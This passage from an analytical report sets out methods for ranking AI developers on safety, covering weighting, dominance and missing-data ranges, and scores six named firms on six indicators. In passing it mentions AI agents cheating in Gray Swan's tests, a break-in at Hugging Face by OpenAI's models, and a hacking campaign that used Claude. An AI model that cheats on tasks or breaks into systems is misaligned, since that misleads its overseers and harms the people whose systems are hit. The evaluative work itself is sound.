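The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Equal weights are also a judgement, because they assume that every indicator matters equally. They can also count the same thing twice. For example, if a scorecard has one indicator for publishing a system card and another for publishing test results, a firm whose system card includes test results gets credit under both. Some index makers give experts a fixed number of points to divide among the indicators. The handbook says this is workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators. This method makes the judgement explicit, but other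 experts would divide the points differently.

It is more honest to calculate each firm's score S under many sets of weights and report its lowest and highest results. If one firm's lowest score is above another's highest, the first firm ranks higher under every set tested. Firms with similar scores will have overlapping ranges, so there may be no clear winner. The evaluator also has to decide which weights are reasonable enough to include.

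### Dominance

Ranking by dominance requires no weights. Firm A ranks above firm B only if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. A firm that dominates another also scores at least as high under any set of non-negative weights.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than each of the other six companies in all six domains. No choice of weights for the domains could therefore move Meta, xAI or any of the other four into the top three. This determines the order of 18 of the 36 possible pairs of companies, much more firmly than the overall scores alone would.

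Dominance leaves other pairs unordered. Anthropic doesn't dominate OpenAI, because OpenAI is slightly ahead in risk assessment. Meta has better grades than Z.ai in four domains and the same F for existential safety, but it does worse on current harms, so neither dominates the other.

Dominance can fail to rank two firms because of one small advantage. A firm that is far better on 36 indicators and slightly worse on one doesn't dominate its competitor. Each indicator added to a scorecard makes this more likely, so dominance works best with a short list of indicators.

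### Missing data as a range

Calculating a firm's score twice, once with the worst possible value for the missing data and once with the best, is better than scoring missing data as zero. Suppose there are six indicators, each worth up to 1 point, and a firm earns 3 points on five of them but has no evidence on the sixth. Its score is between 3 and 4 out of 6, or 50% to 67%. It ranks above another firm only if its lowest possible score is higher than the other firm's highest possible score.

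Statisticians often fill gaps with estimates instead, such as the average for similar cases. The OECD handbook explains when this goes wrong. For example, households with high incomes are less likely to report their income, so an estimate based on the households that answered will be too low. Safety results probably have the same problem, because a firm with an embarrassing failure rate has good reason not to publish it. Most methods for filling gaps assume that this isn't happening, and no statistical test can show whether it is. If any companion apps published their tests, giving Nomi their average result would probably make it look safer than it is.

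Score ranges benefit secretive firms, because a firm that publishes nothing could in principle score as high as any other. A separate score for evaluation transparency, with unpublished evaluations counted as zero, would restore the incentive to publish.

### Six indicators for all three kinds

A ranking of all three kinds of developer needs indicators that make sense for each kind. These six indicators apply to all three, though the details differ by product.

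| Indicator | What earns a full point | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Named safety staff | People or teams whose main job is safety, identified by name or number | Investment |
| Testing of every model in use | Safety tests on all models that users can reach | Practice |
| Published pre-release results | Results and methods for the firm's own safety tests | Publication |
| External evaluation | Outsiders tested safety with the firm's cooperation | Practice |
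| Public incident reports | The firm's own accounts of failures or misuse | Publication |
| Independent test suited to the product | A good result in a test the firm didn't design | Outcome |

Partial evidence earns half a point. Answers that a regulator compelled a firm to give count toward the staff and testing indicators, because those concern what the firm has or does, but not toward the two publication indicators, which concern what it chooses to make public.

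The independent test has to differ by kind of developer. For general-purpose developers, it could measure how often an agent cheats. For companion-app firms, it could use conversations with testers posing as teenagers. For health AI companies, it could use real clinical questions or calls. A full point for Anthropic would therefore mean something different from one for OpenEvidence, and Anthropic's point would not show that Claude is safe for a suicidal 14-year-old.

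Adding up all six indicators also breaks one of the handbook's rules. The handbook criticises innovation indexes that combine research spending with the number of new products, because spending is an input and products are an output. By the same logic, S is closer to a rough measure of visible effort and does not measure safety. Only one of its six indicators is about investment. Someone who cares only about how a product behaves should use only the independent test.

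### Six firms scored

The table applies the indicators to two firms of each kind. A question mark means that the evidence in earlier sections is consistent with any score from 0 to 1, not that the firm does nothing.

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Character.AI | Nomi | Hippocratic AI | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named safety staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |
| Testing of every model in use | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | ? |
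| Published pre-release results | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| External evaluation | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? | 0.5 to 1 |
| Public incident reports | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Independent test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | ? |

Anthropic and OpenAI have named their safety teams, publish system cards and let outsiders test their models. Their best models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests. Both companies clearly test their newest models, but they may not have tested every older or cheaper one still in use. OpenAI publicly described its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with regularly reporting on malicious uses it has disrupted. In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of a hacking campaign that had used Claude.

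Character.AI's and Nomi's scores for staff and testing come from their answers to eSafety, which didn't verify them. Both companies get zero for the independent test because Common Sense Media rated their apps "Unacceptable" for teenagers in April 2025, before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s.

Hippocratic AI gets a full point for publishing the results of its test calls, and at least half a point for testing successive versions of its agent. OpenEvidence gets at least half a point for external evaluation because it cooperated with Feng and colleagues, who did not assess harm in their comparison. OpenEvidence's score for independent testing remains undecided because the two large comparisons contradict each other.

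The next table shows the values of S that these scores produce, as percentages. The first column uses equal weights and the lowest possible score wherever the evidence is incomplete, as many scorecards would. The second keeps those low scores but covers every set of weights that gives each indicator between 10% and 30% of the total. The third uses equal weights but treats missing data as ranges. The last varies the weights and uses those ranges.

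| Firm | Equal weights, lowest scores | Many weightings, lowest scores | Equal weights, ranges | Many weightings, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 92 | 85 to 95 | 92 to 100 | 85 to 100 |
| OpenAI | 92 | 85 to 95 | 92 to 100 | 85 to 100 |
| Character.AI | 33 | 20 to 60 | 33 to 67 | 20 to 80 |
| Hippocratic AI | 25 | 15 to 45 | 25 to 100 | 15 to 100 |
| Nomi | 8 | 5 to 15 | 8 to 42 | 5 to 65 |
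| OpenEvidence | 8 | 5 to 15 | 8 to 100 | 5 to 100 |

Much of the ranking in the first column results from missing data, shown as question marks. It puts Character.AI above Hippocratic AI and ties OpenEvidence with Nomi. When a range of possible scores replaces each missing value, either health AI company could rank anywhere from near the bottom to joint first.

Anthropic and OpenAI rank above both companion-app firms in every column. Even in the last column, their lowest score, 85, is higher than Character.AI's highest, 80. Anthropic and OpenAI tie throughout because six coarse indicators can't distinguish two companies that both do well on nearly all of them.

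Dominance orders fewer of the 15 pairs. It would order eight if missing data were given the lowest possible scores, but when missing data are treated as ranges, it orders only two, placing Anthropic and OpenAI above Nomi. These are the only orderings that hold under both the weighted sum and dominance with those ranges.

They would also hold under a harsher independent test. Common Sense Media rated Claude and ChatGPT "Unacceptable" for teenagers' mental-health support, and using that rating would cut Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores on the indicator to zero. Both companies would then tie with Nomi on that indicator and still be no worse on the other five. However, the result partly reflects Nomi's small size, so ranking below Anthropic is not evidence that Nomi's staff care less about safety.

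Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI dominates Character.AI, because Character.AI told a regulator that it red-teams every model in use. If Anthropic and OpenAI could show the same, both would dominate it, and the number of settled pairs would double. Character.AI looks better than Nomi on staff and testing, but with equal weights, Nomi would rank higher if it had full marks for external evaluation and incident reports while Character.AI had none. That seems unlikely, and each company could confirm it or rule it out by answering two questions.

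The health AI companies need more than that. Hippocratic AI has a settled score on only one indicator, and OpenEvidence has none. The easiest gaps to fill are the number of safety staff and the share of models tested, since even firms as small as Nomi gave eSafety usable answers on both. The independent test would take the most work, particularly for Hippocratic AI, because outsiders would need access to its voice agent and clinicians would have to judge the calls.
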